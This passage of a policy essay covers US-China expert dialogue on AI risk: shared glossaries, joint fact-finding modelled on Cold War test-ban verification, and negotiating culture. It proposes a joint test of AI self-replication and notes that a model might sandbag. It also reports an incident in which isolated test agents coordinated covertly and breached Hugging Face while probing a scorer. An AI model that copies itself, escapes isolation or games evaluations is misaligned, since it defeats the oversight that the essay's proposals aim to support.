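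However, the published lists include very little of that explanation. Brookings and Tsinghua published their texts in separate documents, so readers have to find the differences themselves. Even people close to the project describe the result inaccurately. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps to fund it, called it a "common glossary" at the Brookings event, and Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, an article in the state-run China Daily, called it a "shared glossary". Anyone relying on either description would conclude that the two countries' experts had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is.

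Forrest also credited the glossary with the agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi, in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is doubtful, because the experts had already reached that understanding when Brookings described the talks in spring 2024, months before either list came out. The dialogue may have influenced the presidents, but there is no good evidence that the definitions did.

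### Words without acts

Some people regarded the five powers' glossary as a distraction from disarmament. Rose Gottemoeller, then the senior American official for arms control, defended it as a necessary step towards understanding. Britain led on verifying disarmament, France on a common reporting format and China on the glossary, according to the think tank BASIC (2015). The critics had a point, because the glossary is the only one of these that governments can finish without revealing anything about anyone's weapons.

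The five kept favouring the glossary, which was easier than explaining their nuclear doctrines. When they resumed formal meetings in 2019 after a two-year pause, they agreed to continue it, but promised only to explore the possibility of explaining their doctrines at an event for other states (Hoell, 2019). Des Browne, who had proposed talks among the five as British defence secretary in 2008, acknowledged in a European Leadership Network paper (2020) that they had agreed on definitions. But he was still disappointed by the lack of progress on disarmament, and had begun calling the process "a cartel".

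It is hard to show that the glossary displaced anything better, since the five would probably not have disarmed without it. But Browne's complaint gives organisers of AI talks a reason to limit the time they spend on vocabulary, because a delegation that wants to avoid a subject can always ask for another definition.

Agreement on words also does little to restrain behaviour, because a glossary can only prevent trouble that comes from misunderstanding. The P5 (2021), which include Russia, submitted the second edition of their glossary on 31 December 2021. Eight weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and President Putin put its nuclear forces on alert.

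Another weakness of parallel lists is that each side can use them to print its official position. The Chinese entry on autonomous weapons comes straight from the government's paper for the United Nations, so the definition includes the government's argument that general bans could harm countries' legitimate defence. Dong herself argues in *人工智能的最大风险是什么?* that governments and companies compete to promote the accounts of AI risk that suit them, so experts who define the risks are also taking part in that competition.

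### Which kind to choose

Parallel definitions are the better choice for exploratory talks because they are quicker and either side can revise its own without asking the other, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. The American experts call their list a "living document" for this reason.

An hour per term would probably be enough for a workshop. Each side would send its definition beforehand and then, as in Kelman's session on needs and fears, restate the other's until the other side accepted the summary. The participants would then apply both definitions to the same few cases, such as the drone that its crew can recall, and together write one sentence on where the answers differ. If the Brookings and Tsinghua teams added such a sentence to each pair of definitions, outsiders could learn much of what the teams learned in Munich. The IDAIS scientists, who sign a single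 statement, could attach a similar note on any word whose meaning differs between the two languages.

People need a shared definition when they have to act on a word together. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 will not work well if one government calls about every misbehaving system and the other only about those it can't switch off. Negotiating one meaning of "loss of control" could take years, but the experts could leave the term undefined and agree on a short list of events that require a call. That list could immediately include an AI agent from one country entering the other's hospital computers without permission, whatever each side calls it.

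## What can joint fact-finding settle?

With a list of events that require a call, Washington and Beijing would know when to talk, but not what had happened. If an AI agent from one country entered the other's hospital computers, American and Chinese engineers might well disagree about how it got there, and each government would probably believe its own engineers. Joint fact-finding is meant to prevent this by having both sides design one inquiry together. American mediators have used it mostly in environmental disputes, where each side would otherwise hire its own scientists to contradict the other's.

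### The steps

Karl, Susskind and Wallace (2007), in *A Dialogue, Not a Diatribe*, divide joint fact-finding into six steps. The parties first find out who has a stake in the dispute and whether an inquiry would help. Next, they decide what part scientists will play and which questions need answers. They then choose the methods. The experts do the work and check back regularly with the parties. Everyone evaluates the results, including how much they depend on the experts' assumptions. Finally, the experts explain the findings to policymakers and the public.

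Rivals would have to agree on what the question is, how to answer it, who should answer it, what each possible result would mean, and how to report disagreement. They should agree on all this before anyone has seen a result, because afterwards each side knows which method favours it.

The process also needs a neutral professional to run it, and all the main groups have to take part. The body that will make the decision has to promise in writing to explain any departure from the group's recommendations. Unofficial AI experts can't meet this last condition by themselves, because no government has made them such a promise.

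According to Mostashari's *Building the Role of Science in Environmental Policy Processes*, J. R. Ehrmann and B. L. Stinson, who described joint fact-finding in 1999, add that everyone must share information and that the inquiry should start before opinions harden. It is probably too late to start one on American chip controls, but not on how AI agents misbehave.

Karl and colleagues describe three cases, one of them in four Maine towns where a paper mill employed about 35% of the workforce. In the early 1990s a television programme called the area "Cancer Valley" and suggested that the mill might be to blame. Residents, officials, businesses and unions formed a coalition to investigate. Some members wanted to know whether the mill caused cancer, others only whether the towns had more cancer than the rest of the state. They chose the second question, which was easier to answer, and agreed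 on an epidemiologist after rejecting several candidates.

When he finished, the members could not agree on what his results meant. The scientists they asked to review the study disagreed too. The coalition published a range of interpretations. Nine of the ten members of its technical committee endorsed the committee's report, and the tenth wrote a letter explaining his concerns. Nobody ever confirmed or refuted the charge against the mill, but the towns got free health screening and programmes to reduce smoking and radon.

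A group in San Jose, California, had more success with a dispute over flood control on the Guadalupe River. Its members agreed on criteria for flood protection and wildlife before their experts compared designs, and within seven months they had chosen one. They compared the designs by things engineers can estimate, such as water temperature.

Karl and colleagues chose these cases as successes, and Susskind founded the institute that ran the Maine process. But others who favour the method describe similar limits. In *Building shared understanding and advancing shared governance through multi-stakeholder joint fact finding*, Schenk (2019) compared cases on renewable energy, desalination and climate adaptation, and concluded that joint fact-finding can stop people fighting over data but can't settle differences in priorities or in how much risk they will tolerate.

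### Geneva, 1958

Scientists from four Western and four Eastern bloc countries tried something similar in Geneva in July and August 1958, to find out whether a ban on nuclear tests could be policed. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower had insisted on an answer before any political talks, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first objected that experts could not solve a political problem.

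The scientists agreed fairly easily on how to detect explosions in the air and the sea. Underground explosions were harder because their seismic waves look much like those of earthquakes, and the scientists had data from only one, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier.

Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, describe how the delegations reached a compromise. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events of one kiloton or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a version of his plan, and newspapers reported a network of 170 to 180 posts (N.Z. Press Association, *Geneva Report*).

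Much of the gap between 650 posts and 170 depended on how small an explosion the network had to detect. That choice depends on how much risk of cheating a government will accept, so the compromise settled a political question as well as a scientific one. The experts left open whether a country could veto an inspection on its own territory. They also agreed on no way to revise their conclusions, even though these rested on a single explosion.

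The United States set off seven more underground explosions that October, and five produced useful seismic signals. American seismologists concluded that small tests would be much harder to identify than the Geneva experts had thought. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that James Fisk, who had led the American experts, told officials in private that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, so the conclusion was more than a bargaining tactic. Soviet diplomats refused to consider the data for months. When the scientists met again in November 1959, they split along national lines.

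They disagreed, for example, about how strong a signal an explosion of a given size produces. If M is the seismic magnitude and Y the size of the explosion in kilotons, the two formulas were:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. A weaker signal is harder to pick out because small earthquakes are more common than large ones. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were at least as strong as a one-kiloton test. The Soviets first put the number at 7,400 and then at 3,000, compared with 10,000 in the 1958 estimate. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the two sides nearly agreed about explosions of that size and disagreed most about the small ones that a country that cheated would be most likely to try.

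The Soviets got their formula partly by leaving out the smaller explosions and all readings from between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, which they considered unreliable. The Americans used everything. Seismologists can have good reasons to exclude readings, but the Soviets gave theirs after the results had come in, and the exclusions helped their government's case. The delegations also argued about the American seismograph, which didn't match the specifications both sides had agreed in 1958. According to Barth, no Soviet scientist defended it and no American criticised it.

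Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated the experts' 1958 report almost as a treaty that new data could not change, while the Americans wanted to reopen it. If the experts had agreed in Geneva on which instruments to use, which readings to exclude and what new evidence would require another look, the two sides would have had less to argue about a year later.

The physicist Hans Bethe is a partial exception to the national split. He was a leading American supporter of a test ban, but he argued for a theory that threatened it. Under this theory, a large underground cavity could weaken an explosion's signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 300-kiloton bomb could look like a one-kiloton one.

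The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground. Richards and Zavales concluded from the more than 1,500 underground tests of the next three decades that seismologists could monitor such tests far better than the negotiators had believed. By the late 1960s, seismologists had the monitoring capability that the United States had wanted in 1963. Neither delegation could have shown in 1959 that this was possible, with data from only six explosions.

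### Kazakhstan, 1986

American and Soviet scientists did better when they collected data together. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. The American physicist Thomas Cochran and Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Academy who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, led the project. By July American seismologists had instruments running at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, about 200 kilometres from the main Soviet test site. Two more stations in Kazakhstan followed.

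The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1985, so the stations had no Soviet nuclear explosions to record at first. They measured earthquakes and background noise, and in 1987 they recorded chemical explosions of 10 to 20 tons (0.01 to 0.02 kilotons). The ground was quiet, and the old, hard rock carried seismic waves well, so small explosions there would be fairly easy to detect.

The finding also affected the Reagan administration's accusation, based largely on seismic magnitudes, that the Soviet Union had probably broken a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests. The rock under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the seismic waves than the rock in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb gives a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. If the difference were 0.3 on the magnitude scale, the American formula of 1959 would make a 100-kiloton Soviet explosion look like 200 kilotons. Seismologists had already suspected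 an error of this kind, and the stations gave them measurements from close by.

In 1988 the two governments ran the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Two years later they ratified the 1974 treaty that set the 150-kiloton limit. The private project was not the only reason for these steps, since Gorbachev already wanted to show that he would accept inspection. But the project proved that the Soviet government would let Americans put instruments near its main test site, which many in Washington had doubted.

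When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it had the stations switched off during its own explosions. The scientists learned how seismic waves travel through the rock in Kazakhstan but could not use the stations to measure a Soviet bomb. Companies with advanced AI models would probably accept no more than a similar arrangement, in which they share a method of measurement but withhold the results.

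### How much joint work is there on AI?

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between coordination, in which parties pursue a shared goal separately, and collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Kazakhstan stations were an example of collaboration. Most of what Americans and Chinese have done on AI risk has been coordination at best.

The closest thing to a shared assessment is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated an advisory panel. Chinese experts took part, including Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as senior advisers. The United States government, which had backed the first edition, declined to back this one, but American scientists still took part. The report is therefore evidence of cooperation between experts,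 not governments.

The contributors reviewed published research and ran no tests. They could report that experts disagree about the likelihood of losing control of AI, but they could not settle such disagreements with new measurements. In this respect the report resembles the 1958 conference more than the 1986 project.

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024, which Bucknall and colleagues give as an example of collaboration. A wider network of institutes, including those of Singapore, Japan and Kenya, has since run several joint exercises. The first, on an American model, showed that small differences in how testers run the same test can change the scores. China's counterpart organisation, formed in 2025, did not belong to the network when these exercises took place.

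Without joint testing, each country examines the other's models alone. In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. Even if the figure is right, a Chinese reader had as much reason to distrust it as the Americans had to distrust the Soviet formula. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, and the commerce secretary used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI.

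Even the research on which safety topics rivals can safely share comes mostly from one side. None of Bucknall's co-authors worked at a Chinese institution. Siddiqui and colleagues read the Chinese documents in the original, but they too were based in the West. Chinese experts might have listed different dangers and ranked further American restrictions first.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a precedent that could help protect secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance flights over each other's territory. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft to check that it carried only the agreed sensors, at the agreed resolution, or could supply the aircraft itself. The 1958 experts had a similar plan for collecting radioactive debris, in which the host country's aircraft would fly a route fixed in advance with observers from every party on board. AI experts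 could adapt this by having a company run an agreed test on its own computers while the other side's observers watch.

### Can a model copy itself?

Self-copying is a good subject for a joint inquiry because the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 have already named it a red line, and because Chinese and British researchers have reached conclusions about it that seem to conflict.

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two AI models had crossed the line on self-replication. Given software tools and told to replicate themselves, Meta's Llama succeeded in five of ten attempts and Alibaba's Qwen in nine of ten. In April 2025, the British AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering the skills a model would need to spread by itself. The best model did well on many of the tasks, but the institute's researchers concluded that no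 current model posed a credible threat of self-replication.

The two teams mostly answered different questions. The Fudan models already had their own files and a computer to run them on, and only had to start a second working copy. The British team also tested whether a model could steal its files from a protected server, get money, pass the identity checks of a company that rents out computers, and keep the copy running. Both sets of results are old by the standards of AI, and a new inquiry might get very different ones. Nobody has tried the design proposed below.

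To write a question they can test, the two sides would first split "copy itself without help" into stages: getting the files, getting a computer, starting the copy and keeping it running. They would also define "help", since a model has had some help if a researcher told it to replicate or if it has special software for the purpose. One workable question would be: "Starting on one machine in a sealed imitation of the internet, can the model get a working copy of itself running on a machine that nobody gave it, within 24 hours and with no human action after the first instruction?" Whether the model would try without the instruction needs a separate test.

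One clear success in ten attempts proves that a model can do something, but ten failures prove much less, as do five crisis games without a war. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about one time in twenty. Ruling out a success rate above 5% with the same confidence takes about 60 failures in a row. The sides would also need to agree beforehand which attempts to discard, such as those in which the imitation network crashed, to avoid repeating the argument of 1959. Even after 60 failures, they could not rule out that the model had recognised the test and held back.

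The teams should start with one American and one Chinese model whose files anyone can download, since neither company would have to reveal anything. Using a model from each country also means that neither delegation is singled out for blame. Companies could later run the same test on their private models with observers present.

Each side would choose two testers, and an institute in a third country, perhaps Singapore, would host the computers. The American and Chinese pairs would test both models independently and then exchange their work. If their results differed, they could check the software for the cause before questioning each other's motives. The host should keep the full instructions and tools and publish only the results, because a method that reliably gets a model to copy itself is also dangerous.

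**The meaning of each result.** The teams would sign something like the table below before the first attempt.

| Result | What both sides accept | What each has promised to do |
|---|---|---|
| At least one complete copy | The model can copy itself under these conditions | Tell the developer first, then brief their own officials with the same text |
| Some stages but never all | The model fails at a stage that the teams name | Repeat the test on the next version |
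| No stage completed | The test has not shown that the model can do it | Publish the number of attempts and never call the model safe on this evidence |
| The teams' results differ | Something in the set-up or scoring differs | Exchange software and repeat, then publish both results if they still differ |

The promises bind only the experts, so a successful copy would not oblige Beijing or Washington to restrict a model, or do anything else, unless the governments had agreed to it beforehand. Now that an official dialogue exists, the experts could ask it to commission the test and promise a written reply. That would come closer to meeting Karl and colleagues' third condition. But officials may hesitate if they can guess whose model will do worse.

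A member who rejects the conclusion would briefly explain why in the same document, as in Maine. Each finding would list the model's version, the date and the developments that would reopen it. Six months might be a sensible limit on how long a finding stands, because new software tools can make even an unchanged model more capable.

The inquiry could settle whether a particular model copied itself in a particular test, but not how much risk is acceptable or whether a company should release a model that succeeds once in 60 attempts. Chinese and American experts could agree on every number and still disagree on those questions. Some of the people needed for a joint test already know each other. Two members of the Fudan team wrote a paper on safeguards with Western researchers in 2025, although it proposed measures and involved no joint testing.

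### Could rivals have investigated the Hugging Face breach together?

In July 2026 AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. In August METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reported on the breach in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

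China had an interest in the case, because Chinese companies also publish their models on Hugging Face. But OpenAI seems very unlikely to give Chinese investigators what METR needed, because the agents' messages would presumably show how they broke in, which weaknesses they found and how OpenAI tests its most capable models. American officials would object even if the company didn't. A Chinese company in the same position would probably refuse an American team just as firmly, and China's secrecy laws would give it another reason to do so.

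In a joint inquiry, investigators from both sides might still agree on the number of agents, the order of events and which computers the agents entered, using records from which a neutral host had removed the technical details of the attack. They would find it harder to agree on why the agents attacked. METR inferred the agents' motives from what they wrote, and a Chinese investigator who suspected that a person had told them to attack would want to see every instruction they had received. Those instructions are among the records that OpenAI would least like to share.

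Air accident investigations suggest that countries can examine evidence together without agreeing on what to tell the public. Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the countries that designed and built it may send representatives. When a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, Chinese investigators led the inquiry and worked with Americans on the cockpit voice recorder at a laboratory in Washington. China's regulator has been much less open about the results. In 2025 it refused a request for information on the ground that disclosure could endanger national security.

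For AI incidents, the country where the damage occurred could lead the investigation, the developer's country could send a representative, and the two could agree in writing on what both will publish. The Hugging Face breach would not have qualified as an international case, since the developer and the victim were both American, but it could serve as a rehearsal. Chinese experts could read METR's report and list the records they would have needed to believe it if the victim had been a Chinese hospital. American experts could make the same list for an attack by a Chinese company's agents. Companies could use the two lists to decide which records to save before an engineer shuts down the agents and erases the evidence.

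## How do face, rank and habits of speech shape US-China sessions?

To compare lists like these, one side would have to tell the other that its records were not good enough. Guides for Western negotiators often say that Chinese participants make such criticisms indirectly or in private, while Americans make them directly. A public Brookings event in January 2025 seemed to fit this pattern. When a journalist asked how the two countries' approaches to military AI differed, Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the dialogue's crisis scenarios, answered that the United States had published its policies and that "we're still waiting" for China's. None of the three Chinese experts on the panel replied.

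They could have cited the paper on autonomous weapons that their government wrote for the United Nations. Perhaps they didn't want to embarrass a colleague in public, or could not discuss their army's policy on the record. The moderator also moved straight to the next question. A facilitator would need a different remedy in each case.

### Two Chinese words for face

The anthropologist Hu Hsien Chin explained in 1944 that Chinese has two words for face. *Mianzi* is the prestige that comes from success, position or connections, and people can give it to one another. *Lian* is the respect a community has for someone's moral character. A scientist loses some mianzi if a rival points out an error in his chart, but if it turns out that he invented the data, he loses lian, which is much harder to get back.

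In 1955 the sociologist Erving Goffman, drawing partly on Chinese accounts, described how people everywhere defend their face, the image of themselves that they present to others. Stella Ting-Toomey, a communication scholar, built her 1988 face-negotiation theory on this idea, arguing that cultures differ mainly in whose face people care about. She expected members of individualistic cultures, such as the United States, to care more about their own face and so try to win the argument. She expected members of collectivistic cultures, such as China, to care more about the other person's face and so avoid the argument or look for a solution that suits both sides.

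### What the surveys found

For *Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict* (2003), Oetzel and Ting-Toomey tested the theory by surveying 768 students: 208 in China, 206 in Japan, 169 in Germany and 185 in the United States. Each student recalled a recent conflict and rated statements about it from 1 to 5. The paper gives one set of averages for China and Japan combined and another for Germany and the United States, so the Chinese scores can't be separated from the Japanese ones. The last column below is calculated from these averages and assumes that the scores follow a bell curve.

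| What the questions measured | China and Japan | Germany and US | Chance that a random student from China or Japan scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for the other person's face | 3.43 | 3.15 | 61% |
| Concern for one's own face | 3.65 | 3.55 | 53% |
| Avoiding the conflict | 3.03 | 2.16 | 74% |
| Trying to dominate | 3.07 | 3.05 | 51% |
| Looking for a joint solution | 2.97 | 3.22 | 42% |

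The East Asian students cared more about the other person's face, as the theory predicts, but the difference was modest, and they were just as ready to dominate. They also cared slightly more about their own face, which the theory does not predict.

The students differed most in how much they avoided conflict. Concern for face accounted for only 8% of the variation in avoidance among all the students, while the countries they came from accounted for 17%. Something else about those countries must matter, but the survey didn't measure it.

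The researchers asked about conflicts with someone of the same sex and ethnic group, so nobody in the survey described an argument with a foreigner. The Chinese students attended an engineering university, though, which makes them more like AI scientists than most samples would be. They would now be in their mid-forties or older.

An earlier test, *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict*, found that students in China and Taiwan tended more towards obliging and avoiding styles. Oetzel, Garcia and Ting-Toomey (2008), in *An analysis of the relationships among face concerns and facework behaviors*, found that people who care about the other person's face tend to stay calm, apologise and talk in private. This pattern was largely the same in all four countries studied, including the United States.

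### What Americans report about Chinese delegations

Richard Solomon, who worked on China at the National Security Council in the 1970s, wrote the best-known American study of Chinese negotiating, which he divided into stages. Chinese negotiators first cultivate a sympathetic official on the other side and seek agreement on principles. They then draw out the other side's position before showing their own, and may settle quickly at the end. The study's abstract calls this manner "distinctive, but not unique", and traces it to both Western diplomacy and the Marxist-Leninist tradition that China took from the Soviet Union.

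Solomon's evidence covers 1967 to 1984 and is mostly American. He explains in a companion volume, *U.S.-PRC Political Negotiations, 1967-1984* (1985), that he worked largely from English-language records and almost never compared them with the Chinese ones. A later edition of his main study, *Chinese Negotiating Behavior*, includes an essay by the diplomat Chas Freeman on what has changed since.

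More recent accounts also describe a preference for principles. The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about Green-Land and Blue-Land associated this preference with the Communist Party. According to Harris Sliwoski's *Negotiating with Chinese Companies*, the political scientist Lucian Pye gave tactical reasons for it. He argued that concessions are easier to extract while the details are still open, and that a negotiator can later accuse the other side of breaking the principle. For example, if experts had agreed that AI should benefit all countries, a Chinese participant could call American chip controls a breach.

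Rank causes arguments before anyone meets. In *What to Expect When You're Expecting the PLA*, published by War on the Rocks, US Air Force China specialist Eric Chan writes that the Chinese army may try to have a senior colonel treated as the equal of an American brigadier general. He has seen negotiations over dinner seating. He also warns that hosts call a visitor a "new friend" after the first drinks and an "old friend" after several trips, and ask for more each time.

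Americans often hear that the head of a Chinese delegation speaks first and that junior members wait for an invitation. This is normal in official meetings, but hardly anyone has published an account of who speaks when in the AI dialogues. At the Brookings event, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, commented on AGI only after Dong Ting, a fellow at her institute. Lu Chuanying, who said he was giving only his personal view, doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and Xiao then added that scientists in China debate the question fiercely. A moderator chose the speakers, which may be enough to change the usual order.

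Chinese officials aren't always indirect either. In October 1971 Henry Kissinger offered Premier Zhou Enlai a draft communiqué that stressed agreement and blurred the disagreements. Zhou rejected it and wanted each side to state its differences openly, which they did. In March 2021 Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, criticised the United States at length in front of the cameras in Anchorage, Alaska. The Diplomat's *Do the Anchorage Talks Represent a New Normal for US-China Relations?* (2021) called this a sign that Chinese diplomats would answer perceived disrespect with more disrespect. A British guide by the Council on Geostrategy (2023) says that Chinese negotiators generally start out confrontational, partly as a deliberate way to put foreigners on the defensive.

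### How Americans look from the other side

The Jakarta Post's *Chinese delegation faults United States on protocol at Alaska talks* (2021) reports that the Chinese delegation at Anchorage complained that the Americans, who spoke first, had greatly overrun their time and been "inhospitable". Yang's reply was much longer than the American opening, but the complaint shows that Chinese officials also noticed manners, and that they minded being criticized by their hosts in front of reporters.

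Chinese participants also meet a new set of Americans every few years, which gives them good reason to ask how long an American promise will last. Solomon estimated that American officials could readily consult only three to five years of records, while their Chinese counterparts kept their own verbatim notes. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the official AI channel opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue after the change of president. In April 2026 the White House forced out the new head of the government's AI testing centre after four days.

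Americans can also seem to be in a hurry. Chan warns his own side against trying to shorten a long negotiation by meeting the Chinese halfway, since the Chinese may accept the concession without offering anything in return.

Open disagreement within an American team may confuse the other side about who speaks for the team. During President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, Kissinger negotiated the communiqué. When State Department officials saw the text, they objected that it mentioned American commitments to other Asian allies but not to Taiwan, and Kissinger had to ask the Chinese to reopen it. Nixon had kept the department out of the drafting, so the disagreement wasn't simply a result of American frankness.

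### Culture or chain of command?

When Ryan Hass asked why Chinese experts doubted AGI, Dong gave both a cultural and a practical explanation. She cited the Chinese philosophy of learning, and she said that Chinese start-ups need to earn money quickly, while American investors can wait longer for research to pay off. Many of the habits above also have both kinds of explanation.

Even if culture made no difference, the head of a Chinese delegation would still speak first, because he answers for what it says and might have to withdraw a junior colleague's remark. The delegation would still prefer to discuss principles, which Beijing has already approved, rather than details that may belong to a ministry with nobody in the room. According to Asia Society, China's foreign ministry lacks the rank to direct the economic planners, the internet regulator, the police or the army. Some of the people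 with the most influence over AI policy may rarely meet Americans.

Chinese participants would still criticise Americans in private, where they would not have to explain it in a report, and loudly when people at home were watching. Many work for organisations with an official line to follow. *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (Santoro, 2022) describes talks whose two Chinese partners were think tanks affiliated with the army and the foreign ministry. Chan writes that a single office closely vets, or dictates, the Chinese army's contacts with foreign forces.

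Americans behave much the same way under similar conditions. A junior American diplomat doesn't contradict the secretary of state in front of a foreign delegation. Guides to the two cultures often compare Chinese people who have superiors to satisfy with Americans who are retired or tenured, a comparison that would show a difference even if the cultures were identical. Soviet officials also exploited vague principles, though they had no Confucian upbringing. Philip Mosely, an American who had negotiated with them in the 1940s, warned in 1951 against relying on "agreement in principle".

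This explanation probably accounts better for official meetings, but it doesn't explain why students with no ministry to report to avoided arguments. The students in Taiwan resembled those in China despite living under a different government, which suggests that culture played a part. This evidence is weak, though, because a single party had run Taiwan under martial law until 1987.

Better evidence would come from people who share a culture but not a chain of command. Researchers could observe experts from Singapore and Taiwan in similar meetings, or Chinese and American officials after they retire. A workshop could also compare how the same Chinese scientist speaks in plenary and alone with one American, with nobody taking notes. In private he has much less reason to worry that his words will be reported, but the American can still lose face. If he becomes blunter, worry about being reported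 probably mattered more than concern for face. Solomon's records suggest this, because officials on both sides saved some of their most sensitive points for dinners, sightseeing and car rides. But a few people in one workshop would prove very little, and some would be more relaxed in private because they dislike large meetings.

### Scientists who belong to both worlds

Even if culture matters, it is a poor guide to individuals. A facilitator who guessed that a Chinese or Japanese student cared more about the other person's face than a German or American student did would be wrong nearly four times in ten. She would probably be wrong more often about people like Zhang Ya-Qin, who earned his doctorate in the United States and worked for Microsoft for more than a decade.

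Ancestry is an even worse guide. Chan reports that Chinese officers take American staff of Chinese descent aside and remind them that "blood is thicker than water". A Chinese-American scientist may also be quiet for reasons unrelated to upbringing. The US Justice Department's 2018–2022 programme against Chinese economic espionage led to charges against several academics, including Gang Chen of MIT, whose case prosecutors later dropped. A facilitator who attributed the caution of Chen's colleagues to Confucian manners would miss the more likely cause, fear of similar charges, and insult them.

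### What organisers can do

A facilitator can settle sensitive points with the heads of delegation before the session. This mostly assumes that the chain of command matters. If the heads know a week ahead that someone will ask about military policy, they can find out what they may say and avoid being surprised in front of their colleagues. The Council on Geostrategy recommends go-betweens who belong to neither team, which suits an outside facilitator. The heads may agree to drop the subject, so the facilitator should ask them how to discuss it, not whether to.

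In a written first round, everyone answers a question on paper before anyone speaks, and the facilitator reads out the answers without names. This should help a lot if people keep quiet out of respect for a senior colleague. It helps less if they fear being reported, because a written answer is a record, and three Chinese colleagues can easily guess which of them wrote it. The facilitator could have all the answers typed in both languages and destroy the originals.

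In **groups of equal seniority**, junior participants who would otherwise defer to a superior, out of politeness or caution, can speak without waiting. But a young researcher with a career ahead of her may take fewer risks than an eminent professor. Organisers should ask each side who its juniors are, because titles don't match between the two countries. For example, presidents of some leading Chinese universities hold the rank of vice-minister, and the American AI testing centre is a government agency while its Chinese counterpart is a network of institutes.

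**Briefing the interpreters.** This is useful under either explanation, because interpreters' choices affect whether a criticism sounds mild or rude, and whether "we will study it", which is often a polite refusal in Chinese, sounds like a promise. They need the texts in advance. By his own account, Chas Freeman, the State Department's interpreter on Nixon's visit, refused to interpret the president's banquet toast because nobody would show it to him. He knew it quoted Mao's poetry and did not want to improvise that in front of China's leaders, so a Chinese interpreter took over.

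Chan advises every American visitor to bring an interpreter, since relying on the host's is a serious disadvantage if the two sides reach an understanding. In a workshop, each delegation's interpreter could check the other's work. Interpreters are usually junior, so the heads of both delegations should tell them openly that they may interrupt anyone to ask what a word means. Participants should know before they start that an interpreter may also have to write a report.

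**Correcting errors in private.** This measure depends on concern for face more than the others do, though the 2008 survey suggests that Americans would welcome it too. For example, a Chinese participant could point out over coffee that the threshold in the American definition of catastrophic risk rises with a nation's population, and the American could raise the problem himself in the next session. The group needs to hear the correction, particularly if others have started to use the figure, but it doesn't have to come from a rival.

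Groups also learn one another's habits by meeting repeatedly. Santoro found that American and Chinese nuclear experts took several years to build trust and "rules of engagement" before they reached more substantive discussions. A new AI group will probably not argue frankly on its first morning.

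## Does keeping the talk technical remove the politics or hide it?

A new group can put off that argument by starting with something technical, such as how to test whether an AI model would help someone make a nerve agent. This approach, called technical framing, presents a disputed matter as a question of science or engineering. American and Chinese experts can then talk for hours without mentioning chips or Taiwan. Defenders of this approach think the politics can wait. Critics think that choosing what to test and what counts as a pass is already political, and that the politics will come back when a government has to act on the results.

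### What technical talk makes possible

Scientists from rival countries largely agree on what counts as evidence. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a model copied itself, an American one can ask for the software and repeat the test, but nobody can check a claim about another country's intentions this way. For example, Singer (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said its results were similar to his company's.

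Technical questions are also safer for participants to discuss. A Chinese professor can tell his superiors that he talked about "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and his report will contain nothing about American policy.

The best-known account of how such experts influence governments is the political scientist Peter Haas's 1992 description of "epistemic communities", networks of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, ways of testing claims and a preferred policy. His main example was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean. In the early 1970s Algeria's president said he would oppose a better environment if it meant less bread for Algerians. Haas found that Algeria and Egypt came to support the clean-up after marine scientists gained influence inside their governments. The United Nations programme also equipped those scientists'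 laboratories, so they could offer their governments more than arguments.

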